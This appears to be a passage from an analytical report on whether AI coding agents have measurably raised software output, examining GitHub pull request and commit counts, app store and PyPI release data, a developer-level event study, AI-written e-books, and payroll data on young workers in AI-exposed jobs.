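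Judging by the same numbers, the true figure is probably well above the minimum. September's 110 million pull requests with a detected agent were six times March's count, which was therefore about 18 million. If that was 17% of March's pull requests, there were about 108 million in all, and 90 million had no detected agent. In September the total was up to 275 million, so up to 165 million had no detected agent. People working by hand are unlikely to have opened 80% more pull requests after six months. Undetected agents probably drafted many of them, though new users and simple automation may also have contributed.

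Outsiders can see only a small fraction of the pull requests that agents open. By Amplifying's count, the six agents it tracks opened about 2.1 million marked pull requests in public repositories in one week of late October, or roughly 9 million a month. GitHub, which has access to everything, found 110 million in September, about twelve times as many. Agents' share of sampled public pull requests was 32.5%, closer to GitHub's 40%, so public data may be a better guide to the share of pull requests that agents open than to the number.

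The public trackers can, however, show when agents work. Copilot's agent opens 22% fewer pull requests a day at weekends, while Claude Code opens slightly more. Amplifying interprets this as a difference between corporate and individual customers, but agents running unattended on a schedule could produce the same pattern.

### What the counts can test

GitHub's counts are strong evidence of load on the platform because GitHub has to pay for the traffic it receives. In October 2025 it began work on a tenfold increase in capacity. By February 2026 it was planning for a thirtyfold increase, mainly because of the growth in agent use, according to its chief technology officer, Vlad Fedorov. Campbell (2026) reported in *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months* that a new traffic peak had caused an outage in August. Over the year GitHub added 4 million processor cores and 160 petabytes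 of storage, which it is unlikely to have bought just to make its figures look better.

Markers are also decent evidence of adoption, as long as the claim specifies the unit, such as projects or commits. Testing whether half of open-source projects use agents is different from testing whether agents write half of open-source commits, and by spring 2026 the visible data were much closer to supporting the claim about projects.

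The number of commits can overstate a productivity gain because, as Becker and colleagues pointed out, splitting the same work into smaller pieces raises the count. Robbes and colleagues found that commits made with agents were larger than those by people alone, so the count can also understate the extra code.

A merged pull request is a slightly better unit, since somebody accepted the change. But a person working alone can merge an agent's work without reading it, and even in established projects, careful review doesn't seem to have kept up with the number of pull requests. In the 2025 report, new pull requests rose by 20% while comments on issues and pull requests stayed flat. Pull requests that agents start also tend to take more work to check, with 87% of them changing more than one file, compared with 79% of the rest.

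According to the 2026 report, repositories created during the year that had an instruction or configuration file for agents averaged eight times as many commits as those without one. GitHub presents this as a correlation, and it doesn't measure how much the agents added. Many new repositories are abandoned experiments or homework, and someone who writes instructions for an agent probably means to keep working on the project. To estimate the agent's effect, a researcher would have to compare projects that were equally active before one group adopted it. Even then, commit counts wouldn't show whether anyone used the software.

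## New apps, packages, games and websites

A commit may never reach a user, so counting finished software, such as apps in a store or games on sale, is a stricter way to check claims about developers. In the best-known check of this kind, *Where's the Shovelware?*, Judge (2025) reasoned that if AI had made many developers several times faster, there should be far more shovelware, which is software made in bulk with little care.

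### Judge's argument

Mike Judge, a developer who took up AI coding tools early, believed they made him about 25% faster. Then he read the trial by Becker and colleagues, in which participants thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, and he ran a similar trial on himself. For each task, Judge estimated how long it would take by hand and flipped a coin. He used AI only if it came up heads, and he recorded his start and finish times.

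After six weeks his median result was 21% slower with AI, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. He estimated he would need another four months of data to tell whether AI was helping him or slowing him down. He thought he could rule out a doubling of his speed, because a gain that large would already have been obvious. The trial had only one participant, who also made the time estimates, so it shows little about anyone else.

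Judge then looked for the effect in other people's work by collecting charts of new iPhone and Android apps, games on Steam (the main online shop for PC games), domain name registrations and new public repositories on GitHub. If the claims were true, he wrote, "We should be seeing 10,000 Tetris clones on Steam." The charts were "flat at best", and nobody could tell from them when developers adopted AI. He concluded that nobody was shipping more than before.

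This was a good test of the claim that most developers had become several times as productive, because it used several data series from different places, each counting finished work. But the charts could not support "nobody". If the developers behind 2% of output had tripled theirs, the total would have risen by 4%, which is too small to see on charts like these.

### What the replies got right

Five days later, Searls (2025) objected in *I've got your shovelware right here* that much of Judge's data stopped around March or April 2025, just when the tools became good enough to matter. Claude Code, for example, came out as a limited preview in February 2025 and more broadly in May, according to the news site The Information. Searls added that even by September, only early adopters were using agents. One manager had given a team unlimited use of Anthropic's models, but no developer had used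 the account in August.

Searls also argued that one example was enough to show that AI could speed up development, and described a small program that took about three hours at the computer and, by Searls's own estimate, would have taken weeks by hand. That is a fair answer to someone who thinks AI never helps, but Judge was asking whether large gains were common. Judge had also just explained why he no longer trusted developers' estimates. And since Searls wouldn't have written the program without AI, it is what METR calls a "Cadillac task", for which the time saved overstates the gain in value.

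Another reader found that the app store graphs were stock images from Statista, a company that sells statistics, and that the underlying numbers were behind a paywall. The Android graph peaked at 140,000 new apps a month, far above any other figure the reader could find. So the reader queried Appfigures, a firm that tracks the app stores, and found that monthly releases had been climbing since about March 2025, from 17,000 to 30,000 for iPhone apps and from 20,000 to 35,000 for Android apps. These levels look too low, because Appfigures' own total for 2024 is equivalent to about 37,000 iPhone apps a month. But if the upward trend is right, it began about six months before Judge published.

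Several readers pointed out that people never publish much of the software they write with AI. One described a flight school that had replaced its paper receipts and spreadsheet with a three-screen web app because no commercial product handled the local tax rules. If many businesses did the same, the number of published products could fall while the amount of software rose. This objection applies less to Steam, where many games come from hobbyists who don't expect to make much money and would presumably publish anyway.

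### App store counts

The number of new iPhone apps released each year mostly fell from 2016 to 2023, then rose. Appfigures' *The App Store Just Logged Its Biggest Release Year* gives more than 1 million new apps in 2016, 731,000 in 2017 and 474,000 in 2018. The pandemic brought a small rise to 491,000 in 2020, but the number fell to 424,000 in 2023, the lowest since 2012. It rose to 448,000 in 2024 and 557,000 in 2025.

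Sensor Tower, another tracking firm, gave The Information similar figures, with the number of new apps falling 48% between 2016 and 2024 and then rising 30% in 2025. *The number of new apps released in the App Store grew 30%* (Sellers, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* report that extends Sensor Tower's count to the end of June 2026.

| Period | Appfigures | Sensor Tower |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 448,000 | About 460,000 (implied by the 2025 figures) |
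| 2025 | 557,000 (+24%) | Nearly 600,000 (+30%) |
| January to March 2026 | +60% on a year earlier | 235,800 (+84%) |
| January to June 2026 | No figure | About 560,000 (doubled) |

The store gained almost as many apps in the first half of 2026 as in all of 2025. That count doesn't measure use, and Sensor Tower found that downloads grew by only 2% over the same half-year.

The two trackers agree that growth was accelerating but differ on how fast. Estimates based on the same tracker's data can also differ. The Decoder's *Vibe coding may be behind a 60 percent spike* reports that the investment firm a16z used Sensor Tower data to get growth of 24% for 2025, while The Information reported 30%. (Vibe coding means describing a program to an AI and accepting the code it writes with little or no checking.) The Appfigures total for 2025 also seems to date from early December, so it may be a projection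 or leave out part of the month. MacStories' *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store*, which repeats the 60% figure for early 2026, advises taking such reports "with a large grain of salt". Anyone testing a claim should choose one tracker in advance and keep to it, because switching from Appfigures to Sensor Tower in early 2026 would have added 24 percentage points to the growth rate.

Appfigures also notes that Google's store for Android apps "tells a very different story", so data from the Android and iPhone stores could lead to opposite conclusions. Besides AI, it attributes the iPhone boom to small developers learning to find customers through TikTok and to subscriptions making small apps profitable. Neither change seems likely to explain why growth went from 24% or 30% in 2025 to 100% in the first half of 2026, though separating the causes properly requires a baseline.

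### What Apple's own records add

Apple's yearly report gives the number of app submissions it reviewed, but not the number of new apps. The *2025 App Store Transparency Report* lists 9,100,620 submissions in 2025, up 17% from the 7,771,599 reported for 2024 in 9to5Mac's *Apple shares full App Store Transparency Report for 2024*. Submissions had risen nearly 13% the year before. Apple attributes the increase to AI, writing in *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) that "powerful AI development tools drive a surge in app submissions".

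A submission can be a new app or an update to an existing one, and an app counts again each time its developer resubmits it after a rejection. Subtracting rejections leaves about 5.8 million approved submissions in 2024 and 7.0 million in 2025, an increase of about 1.2 million. According to the trackers, new apps made up only 110,000 to 140,000 of that increase. Nearly all the rest must have been updates, which therefore rose by about a fifth. Another objection to Judge's test is that developers might be using AI to add features to their existing apps. They do seem to have updated their apps more often in 2025, but nowhere near twice as often.

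The number of first-time publishers grew faster. Apple (2025) reported that more than 220,000 developers published their first app in 2024, and Apple welcomed more than 306,000 new developers in 2025. If both figures count the same thing, there were about 86,000 more newcomers in 2025 than the year before. Even if each published only one app, these additional newcomers would account for between 60% and 80% of that year's growth in new apps. Most of the growth could therefore have come from people who had never published an app before. However, some of the newcomers may be banned publishers returning under other names, since Apple closed 193,000 developer accounts over fraud concerns in 2025.

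The count also depends on Apple's review process. Apple rejected more than 1.2 million new app submissions in 2025, about twice the number of new apps that appeared. Looser or stricter reviewing could therefore change the count substantially even if developers produced the same amount. Slow reviewing could also affect it. The *New York Times* reported that the boom is straining the process, though Apple told the newspaper that it consistently reviews 90% of submissions within 48 hours.

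The total number of apps in the store is a worse measure than the number of new ones, because it also depends on how many apps Apple removes. Apple removed 166,899 apps in 2025, about twice the 82,509 that AppleInsider's *Millions of apps were denied by Apple in 2024 amid fraud crackdown* gives for 2024. The 2025 figure includes 72,271 apps removed in a clean-up of outdated ones. The store still grew by about 211,000 apps, or 11%. Adding back the removals gives a rise of about 378,000, well short of the 557,000 to 600,000 new apps that the trackers counted. Most of the gap is probably apps that developers withdrew themselves, which Apple doesn't list.

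### Python packages

App stores restrict what can be published, but almost anyone can upload a package to PyPI, the Python registry. In March 2026, Gallagher and Dimmendaal of Answer.AI, an AI research company, searched PyPI for what they called the "AI effect" (*So where are all the AI apps?*, 2026). Their question was much the same as Judge's.

They first counted all new packages per month. The chart shows no visible effect from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and the few spikes since 2020 came from spam and malware. But anyone can upload an empty package, so they also studied packages that people use. They took the 15,000 most downloaded packages in December 2025 and grouped them by the year of their first upload. For each package they counted the releases in each 12 months of its life, excluding test versions, then took the median for each group.

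Packages from 2014 had a median of 6 releases in their first year, compared with 10 for packages from 2019 and 13 for those that appeared after ChatGPT. The rise began long before AI could write useful code. Gallagher and Dimmendaal think the adoption of tools such as GitHub Actions is just as likely an explanation as AI. These tools can test a change and publish a new version automatically, so a team that sets them up may go from one release a month to one a week without doing more work. Packages also still got fewer releases as they aged, as they had before AI.

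Gallagher and Dimmendaal then used an AI model to sort the packages into those about AI and the rest. The model's labels matched theirs on 93 of 100 packages. Popular packages about AI had 21 to 26 releases in their first year, while other popular packages stayed at about 10. First-year releases of less popular AI packages rose only slightly.

The only clear jump was in software for using AI, which doesn't show whether AI helped to write that software. People who build AI tools may be better at using them, but if that were the whole explanation, the less popular AI packages should have jumped too. The other explanation is that investors have put a lot of money into AI companies, which can then pay more people to work on these packages. Among the 15,000 packages, those about other subjects outnumbered those about AI by more than six to one for 2021 and by less than two to one for 2024. Gallagher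 and Dimmendaal couldn't tell which explanation matters more, but they were confident that developers as a whole weren't ten times as productive.

The second half of the study has a weakness that the paper doesn't discuss. It covers packages that were popular in December 2025, so the older groups consist only of packages that had survived for years. Those probably differ from typical packages of their time, so comparing 2014 with 2024 is less informative than it looks.

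In April, Gallagher and Dimmendaal added a note to their article to report a change since publication. More than 25,000 new packages had appeared on PyPI in March 2026, nearly twice as many as in March 2025. They were curious whether the increase would last. They didn't report how many of the packages were spam, which had caused the earlier spikes, so a single month is weak evidence. But the increase fits with the app stores, where growth was sharpest at about the same time.

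### Games, websites and project launches

Steam releases are of limited use for testing claims about coding agents, because the number of new games was already growing quickly before agents existed. A member of a forum for users of the Godot game-making software counted 31% more releases in 2024 than in 2023, in *Is building games faster really better?* This is one person's count, and anyone relying on it should check it against Steam's own listings. If it is about right, another rise of 30% in 2025 or 2026 would only continue the old trend, and an effect of agents would be visible only if the rise were much larger. Release counts also don't reflect the size of each game. One reader of Judge's post described a developer who had put ten puzzle games on Steam in a single day, and each of them counts as much as a game that took a studio five years.

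Website counts are worse. Judge used domain registrations, but some people register domains to resell them and never put a website there. Many services that build a website from a description put it at a free address under their own domain, so a thousand new sites may add nothing to the count. There are also more than 350 million registered domains, so a million extra websites, each with its own domain, would raise the total by less than 0.3%. If the total stays flat, that is almost no evidence against a large increase in new websites. New registrations per month would be a better measure, though resellers would still distort it.

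People who have built something often announce it on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, in a post whose title begins "Show HN". In *The shovelware cometh* (February 2026), Santo reported Pete Goldsmith's finding that the number of these posts per month had more than doubled in a year. Santo had found Judge's argument compelling in September, but now called the posts a "canary in the coal mine". He thought the count was conservative because many people promote a project without the label.

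The label may have become more popular, so that people use it for a larger share of the same number of projects. Goldsmith's chart also shows these posts as a share of all submissions, and that share would rise if people posted fewer news stories. A post takes almost no effort to write, so this series shows at most that more people have something to announce. But it picks up new projects quickly, because someone can announce a weekend project on Sunday evening without waiting for a store to review it.

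### How the answer changed in half a year

Sensor Tower's totals allow a rough estimate of what Judge could have seen. Its count for early 2026 was 84% higher than a year earlier, so the count for early 2025 must have been about 128,000. The first half of 2025 had about half as many new apps as the first half of 2026. Subtraction gives the counts for the other periods. Because the published totals are rounded, the monthly figures for the middle of 2025 could be off by several thousand.

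| Period | New iPhone apps per month | Compared with 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 average | 38,000 | – |
| January to March 2025 | 43,000 | +11% |
| April to June 2025 | 51,000 | +31% |
| July to December 2025 | 53,000 | +39% |
| January to March 2026 | 79,000 | +104% |
| April to June 2026 | 108,000 | +181% |

A chart that ended in March 2025 would have shown a rise of about 11%, which is hard to notice beside the peak of 2016. With data up to June, Judge would have found a rise of about a third, which would have contradicted "nobody is shipping more than before" but was still not a flood. The same test in April 2026 would have shown that the number of new apps had doubled. Judge's reasoning therefore held up better than his answer, which was partly out of date when he published it and out of date within about six months.

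Wider adoption alone can produce a change this quick, even if the gain per user stays the same. Suppose developers who use agents publish five times as much as before. If they accounted for 2% of baseline output, the total would rise by 8%, which could easily be mistaken for noise. If they accounted for 16%, it would rise by 64%. When adoption doubles every two months, their share grows from 2% to 16% in only six months. A flat series during a tool's early spread is therefore weak evidence about how much the tool helps its users, although it is good evidence that most developers haven't gained much yet.

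The later surge in releases doesn't prove all of Judge's opponents right, either. Some of them said in the summer of 2025 that AI had already made developers in general ten times as productive. Judge's data were too old to test that claim properly, but Sensor Tower's figures for that summer show a rise of less than 40%, and much of it probably came from newcomers.

Gallagher and Dimmendaal's article went out of date sooner than Judge's. They published it on 12 March 2026, and new packages nearly doubled that same month. Their data on releases ended even earlier. They downloaded their list of popular packages in January, and packages from 2024 had finished their first year by the end of 2025, so the surge in agent use that GitHub dates to late December 2025 came too late to affect those figures. They left the original article unchanged and added the new count above it with a date, so readers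 can see both results and when each applied.

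## How much of the extra code becomes software people use

Commits on GitHub have grown much faster than new apps, but these totals can't show whether the people writing the extra code are also publishing the apps. Demirer and colleagues instead measured the output of more than 100,000 developers before and after each one adopted an AI tool, at six stages of the work, from lines of code to releases.

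### How the study worked

The study covers three generations of tools. The first is autocomplete, which GitHub Copilot offered from 2022. The second is interactive agents, which edit files while the developer watches and approves the changes. The third is autonomous agents, which work on a task alone and then open a pull request. The researchers used confidential Microsoft records to find out when people started using Copilot. For the other tools, they relied on public traces, such as a developer's first commit to a CLAUDE.md file or first pull request from a Codex branch.

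People often try a new tool at the start of a busy spell, so a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute to the tool work they would have done anyway. Demirer and colleagues therefore used an event study, which compares the change in people's work after a dated event with the change among similar people who didn't go through it. They matched each adopter with a developer who never adopted any of the tools, had opened a pull request at the same time one year earlier, and had made a similar number of commits in the eleven weeks before that pull request.

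Going back a year solves two problems. By 2025 many apparent non-users were probably using AI in private, which would have made its effect look too small. The people who really weren't using it may have been less active developers, which would have made the effect look too large. But if GitHub activity was speeding up in 2025 for some other reason, this method would attribute that to AI.

The researchers divided each adopter's weekly output by that person's average over the eleven weeks before adoption, then subtracted the same figure for their match. If an adopter went from 4 commits a week to 9 (up 125%) while the match went from 4 to 5 (up 25%), the effect would be +100%. The researchers put most weight on weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, because people experiment a lot at first. Their data end at the beginning of February 2026, so the results for agents in those weeks include only people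 who started using them by about September 2025.

To check whether their method exaggerates gains, Demirer and colleagues applied it to two tools without AI: GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, and Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. Docker is a particularly good comparison for Claude Code because they dated its adoption the same way, from the first commit to a particular file. Commits spiked when people adopted either tool, but the increase mostly faded within about five weeks. In weeks 21 to 30, commits were 14% higher for GitHub Pro, which is within the margin of error, and 23% higher for Docker. Because Docker may really help people work faster, the researchers treat 23% as the most that busy spells could be adding to their other estimates. Subtracting 23 points from the 109% effect of interactive agents leaves a gain of about 86%.

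### Gains at each stage

The table gives the effects in weeks 21 to 30.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three added up | Docker | GitHub Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% | +183% | +179% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% | +68% | +26% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +180% | +23% | +14% |
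| Pull requests opened | +11% | +65% | +72% | +148% | +22% | −23% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +50% | +4% | +4% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not measured | +30% | +12% | +8% |

The study's best-known results are cumulative gains of 180% in commits, 50% in projects and 30% in releases, which are sums of effects measured on different groups of people. The autocomplete figures come from people who subscribed to Copilot in 2022, and the agent figures from people who adopted agents in 2025. Nobody observed a single group of developers whose commits rose by 180% across all three generations.

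Wordier code from agents inflates line counts but has much less effect on pull requests or releases. Splitting work into more commits would inflate the later counts, so the true drop from lines to releases would be steeper than the measured one. Demirer and colleagues found no sign of such splitting, since lines per commit didn't fall after adoption.

The 20% gain in releases is less certain than the gain in commits. People who adopted Docker also had 12% more releases, so if that increase came entirely from busy spells, interactive agents added only about 8 points, which is within the margin of error. Releases rose 29% for people who adopted Claude Code, but only 1% for users of GitHub's interactive agent and hardly at all for Codex users. The researchers can't tell how much of the difference comes from the tools and how much from the kinds of people who chose them.

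For each week, the researchers counted how many of the projects a developer had worked on in the past twelve weeks published a release. That count goes up if a developer works on more projects, even if no project publishes more often. Interactive agents raised the number of projects by 26%, which could explain much of the 20% increase in releases. However, the release figures include only developers whose projects had published something shortly before the developer adopted the tool, so the figures leave out everyone who released software for the first time because of AI. In the App Store, newcomers may have accounted for most of the growth in 2025.

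All these figures are averages of individual percentage gains, and such an average can be much larger than the percentage growth in total output. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but total commits rise by only 11%. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% for the least active quarter of developers and by 62% for the most active quarter, who make most of the commits. Weighting each quarter by its output gives a rise of about 70% in total commits. Even that may be too high, because the estimate for the most active tenth is only 12% for commits and about zero for releases. A rise of 70% or less is therefore a better starting estimate than 109% for predicting a public total.

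The gains also seem to depend on how good the AI is. Among people who took up Claude Code in its first three weeks, the effect on commits fell from its initial peak, levelled off, then rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. There was no such rise among early users of autocomplete, whose AI model didn't change during the study. Better models therefore probably explain more of the growth than users' growing experience does, and estimates from early 2026 may be too low for the models available now.

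### Why the gains shrink

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with their chain-of-stages model, in which the human work includes checking the code and deciding what belongs in a release. If AI multiplies the output of one stage by G and people do the same amount of work as before at the next one, the next stage's output grows by the factor

[0.75 × G^(−3) + 0.25]^(−1/3).

The 0.75 is the weight on output from the previous stage. The −3 comes from the low elasticity of substitution, 0.25. After fitting both numbers to the autocomplete results, the researchers asked what would happen if agents, like autocomplete, only helped write code.

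| Stage | Autocomplete, model | Autocomplete, measured | Interactive agents, model | Interactive agents, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | +54% | +51% | +58% | +187% |
| Commits | +30% | +36% | +32% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +19% | +11% | +20% | +65% |
| Projects | +13% | +14% | +13% | +26% |
| Releases | +9% | +10% | +9% | +20% |

In the model, releases rise by about 9% whether the amount of code grows by 228% or without limit. Interactive agents did better than this at every stage, which the researchers attribute to agents also helping with later work, such as summarising changes for a reviewer. If they are right, the gap between code and releases should narrow as agents take over more of the checking.

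The model fits the autocomplete results well, but this is not strong evidence because the model has two adjustable numbers and only five results to match. It also assumes that people spend no more time on the later stages, although someone who types less has more time to review. The steep drop from lines to files, which accounts for much of the low elasticity, also appears for GitHub Pro, which contains no AI. Part of the drop may come from noise in line counts, which jump when someone copies a library into a project or commits a large data file. The evidence that gains shrink at later stages is therefore stronger than the evidence that the elasticity is exactly 0.25.

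### New apps and their users

Releases on GitHub may have no users, so Demirer and colleagues also tracked new apps in four stores until May 2026. The monthly number rose most clearly in Apple's App Store. In the Chrome Web Store, new extensions (small programs that run inside the browser) rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000. In Google's store for Android apps, the number fell from over 120,000 a month in mid-2020 to about 42,000 in January 2025, then rose to about 60,000. The number did not increase on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software.

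They then added up how much use each month's new apps attracted in their first three months. Apple doesn't publish downloads, so they used ratings for its store and installation figures for the other two large stores. They left out apps from companies such as Apple and Google, which often come with the device. Total use of new iPhone and Android apps was about the same in 2025 as in 2024. Use of new Chrome extensions fell, but it had already been falling.

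Meanwhile, a larger share of new apps found almost no users. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than 10 ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than 10 downloads rose from 18% to 31%. Combining the iPhone shares with Sensor Tower's counts suggests that roughly 9,000 new apps a month reached 10 ratings in early 2025, and 7,000 to 8,000 a month did later that year. The extra apps apparently didn't add to the number that found even a small audience. That may have changed since, because the number of new apps grew so much in 2026.

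Demirer and colleagues give two possible explanations, which their data can't distinguish. The additional apps may be weak, because AI helps people write and publish an app but not test it, polish it or find out what users want. Or the apps may be as good as before, but users have no more attention to give and no better way of finding them. One way to tell would be to measure how long people keep using a new app after installing it. If the apps are as good as before, people should keep using them about as long as they kept using new apps in 2023. If the apps are weak, more people should stop soon after installing them.

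The researchers also say that their results rule out large benefits for consumers, such as new blockbusters, many small successes or apps that suit people better than the ones they had. That claim is too strong, because somebody may switch to an app that suits them much better without using apps more than before, and most users never leave a rating. Elsewhere in the paper, they say only that the evidence does not strongly support the idea that people found apps that suit them better. They also acknowledge that agents had been available for barely a year, that some new apps may exist to meet demand for AI products, and that ratings and downloads are imperfect measures of value.

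### Abandoned apps and unreviewed games

Another sign of quality is whether anyone keeps a program working. Flathub, a popular source of apps for Linux, now bans nearly all AI-generated submissions, with possible exceptions for "mature, well-maintained projects", according to GamingOnLinux (2026). The developer Evangelos Paterakis looked up 120 projects that Flathub had rejected and labelled "AI Slop", and found that 88 (73%) were no longer under active development, OMG! Ubuntu reported. The code for many had been deleted, and most were only a few months old.

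This is weak evidence about AI-written software in general. Flathub's volunteers apply the label when, for example, a submitter seems to be using a chatbot to answer their questions, so it picks out careless submitters as well as AI use. Some developers may have given up because Flathub rejected them. People also abandon most hobby projects they write by hand, and the count includes none of those for comparison. Paterakis acknowledged that the method wasn't rigorous.

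Valve, which owns the game store Steam, labels games "limited" and restricts some of their features until they show enough sales or players. The forum post *Is building games faster really better?* found that recent growth in releases was concentrated in these games. Between 2023 and 2024, the number of games with 1 to 9 reviews rose by 43%, while the number with 500 or more rose by 19%. Several replies pointed out that AI was still a minor tool for making games in 2024, and that free game-making software and tutorials had also improved.

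Since January 2024, Valve has required developers to disclose AI-generated content, so games with and without it can be compared. *Three years of AI on Steam* (fragwyz, 2026) covers 53,597 games released between mid-2023 and mid-2026. By mid-2026, about a third of new games carried a disclosure, and these games accounted for 60% to 90% of the growth in releases, depending on the period. They were only about 55% as likely as other games from the same month to reach 100 reviews, and this ratio hadn't improved in two years. However, most disclosures mention art, and a game with one AI-made picture counts the same as one that is almost entirely AI-generated. The figures therefore measure the effect of AI images much better than the effect of coding agents.

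The number of successful games can rise even when the success rate falls, if enough new games appear. In 2024, the number of games with 500 or more reviews rose by 224, even though their share of the total fell. Whether users benefit therefore depends on the number of good products as well as the average quality. The clearest evidence on that comes from books.

### What happened with books

Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, studied e-books on Amazon, where new releases rose from about 100,000 a month before ChatGPT to over 300,000 in late 2025. They ran AI-detection software on previews of about 48,000 books. It detected almost no AI text in books released up to 2022, but flagged about 30% of new books in 2023, 45% in 2024 and more than 60% during 2025. These shares are close to what we would see if AI accounted for all the growth since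 2022. Official registrations don't reflect this growth. ISBN registrations fell between 2023 and 2024, and copyright registrations showed no surge, because many self-publishing authors use neither.

The researchers measured use by counting readers' ratings, after checking that ratings track sales and adjusting for how long each book had been out. Books with AI text got about 61% fewer ratings than other books in the same category and month. Most of this gap arose because inexperienced authors and authors whose earlier books had sold poorly were more likely to use AI. When the researchers compared books by the same author, just over a third of the gap remained. The gap also narrowed between 2023 and 2025.

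But with three times as many books, readers had more decent ones to choose from. Suppose 1,000 books come out each month and 10% are decent. If the number of books triples and the decent share falls to 5%, there are 150 decent books instead of 100. Reimers and Waldfogel found something like this by ranking the books in each category and month. The top 200 were about as popular as before, and lower-ranked books were more popular than books at the same rank used to be.

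The study estimated that AI books raised consumer surplus, the value readers get from books beyond what they pay, by less than 1% in 2023, over 3% in 2024 and about 7% in 2025. *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a summary from NBER, the economics research organisation that published the study, reports that surplus would have fallen by 13% if the number of books had stayed the same while their average quality dropped.

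These estimates depend heavily on the method. In the January version of their study, Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that AI could eventually raise surplus by a quarter to a half. The latest version, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, reports that AI books have raised it "only modestly". The January figure was a long-run projection, so the two estimates don't measure quite the same thing, but they differ enough that no precise figure is reliable. The direction is better supported. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026), a separate study of 14,419 self-published novels, also found that books with substantial AI text made up a smaller share of sales than of titles, but still sold on a commercial scale.

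AI products can also replace other people's work, which counts of new products don't show. Authors who were publishing before ChatGPT have released more books since, and their output without AI has been stable. But Samuel Goldberg and Lam (2025) found that AI images crowded out other images on a large marketplace, although the variety and quality of the images on sale rose.

The results for books don't apply directly to apps. A reader who enjoys one detective novel may buy ten more, but most people need only one to-do list app. That may be why tripling the number of books gave readers more books worth reading, while the extra iPhone apps of 2025 don't seem to have increased the number of apps that found an audience.

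### Software that nobody publishes

Judge's critics argued that much of the software people write with AI is never published, and the study of GitHub developers can't show whether they're right. It covers only activity in public repositories and the stores, so it leaves out companies' internal software. It also excludes Replit and Lovable, which let people who aren't developers build apps by describing them. About three quarters of the people who use autonomous agents are missing too, because they use them only in private repositories.

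There is also good reason to expect private gains to shrink less, because someone who builds a booking tool for their own shop doesn't have to package it, get it through a store's review or persuade strangers to install it. Those are some of the stages at which extra code fails to turn into extra use. If the tool saves its maker an hour a week, that is a real gain that no public indicator records.

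However, a tool with one user has to help that person a lot to matter as much as an app with thousands of users. People may also build tools they would never have paid for, like the dashboard in METR's example. Software inside a large company still needs testing, security checks and maintenance, so gains there could shrink as much as they do in public software. People can also abandon private tools as easily as public ones, without anyone like Paterakis counting them. Without evidence of use, people could use the argument to explain away any flat series, as they can with the productivity J-curve.

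GitHub could help answer this question by repeating the study on private repositories, counting how often teams put new versions into use instead of how often they publish releases. Outsiders would have to trust its figures, but the method is already public. Services such as Replit and Lovable could report how many of the apps people build still have at least one weekly user three months later. Counting apps with a single user is important because a threshold of 10 users, like the one for Chrome extensions, would exclude the tools in question.

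Sales of commercial software might show the effect too. If small businesses are replacing bought programs with their own, they should be cancelling subscriptions for software that is easy to copy, such as booking systems and simple invoicing. They should be much slower to cancel payroll software, where a mistake could break the law. If sales fell only in the easy-to-copy categories, that would be decent evidence of replacement. If payroll software sales fell too, businesses could just be short of money.

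Researchers could also ask a random sample of businesses to list the tools they built in a given month, then ask six months later which ones they still use and what they used before. The answers would still be self-reported, but it is much easier to say, and to check, whether a business still prints its receipts with a program it built than how many hours the program has saved.

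## Headcounts, hiring and national productivity figures

Software that a company builds for its own use never reaches an app store, but if it makes the staff more productive, it should eventually affect the company's payroll or output. The number of employees alone is a poor test, because it can go up or down when people become more productive. Suppose 100 people make 1,000 units a month, and AI raises each person's output from 10 units to 12.5. The company then needs 80 people if it still sells 1,000 units a month, or 120 if sales grow to 1,500.

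| | Price | Units sold | People needed | Units per person | Revenue per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand stays the same | $100 | 1,000 | 80 | 12.5 | $1,250 |
| The price falls and demand grows | $80 | 1,500 | 120 | 12.5 | $1,000 |

The company cuts a fifth of its staff in one case and adds a fifth in the other, with the same gain per person. More generally, if people become g times as productive, the price falls in proportion, and a 1% price cut raises sales by about ε%, then headcount is multiplied by g^(ε − 1). Headcount falls if ε is below one and rises if it is above one.

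Output per person is therefore a better measure than headcount, but outsiders rarely know how many units a company makes. They usually have to use revenue per employee instead, which anyone can calculate from companies' annual reports. In the second row of the table, revenue per employee is $1,000, the same as before AI, because the price cut passed the whole gain on to customers.

Revenue per employee can also rise without any gain in productivity. If a company moves 20 of its 100 employees to a contractor who does the same work, the figure rises by 25%. The same happens if it replaces them with an AI service that costs as much as their wages. Value added is revenue minus what a company buys from others, adjusted for prices. Value added per hour worked corrects for both cases, but not for servers the company buys outright, because value added doesn't subtract the cost of equipment wearing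 out.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence on jobs comes from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with over 26 million American workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million employees at a time. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could help with and split them into five groups.

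After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the three least exposed groups. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the least exposed groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by 4%.

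The gap came from companies hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs. Young people already in those jobs were no more likely to leave or lose them than before. Young people's employment fell only in occupations where, according to records of how people use Claude, people mostly use AI to do a task for them, and held up where they mostly use it to help them do the task themselves.

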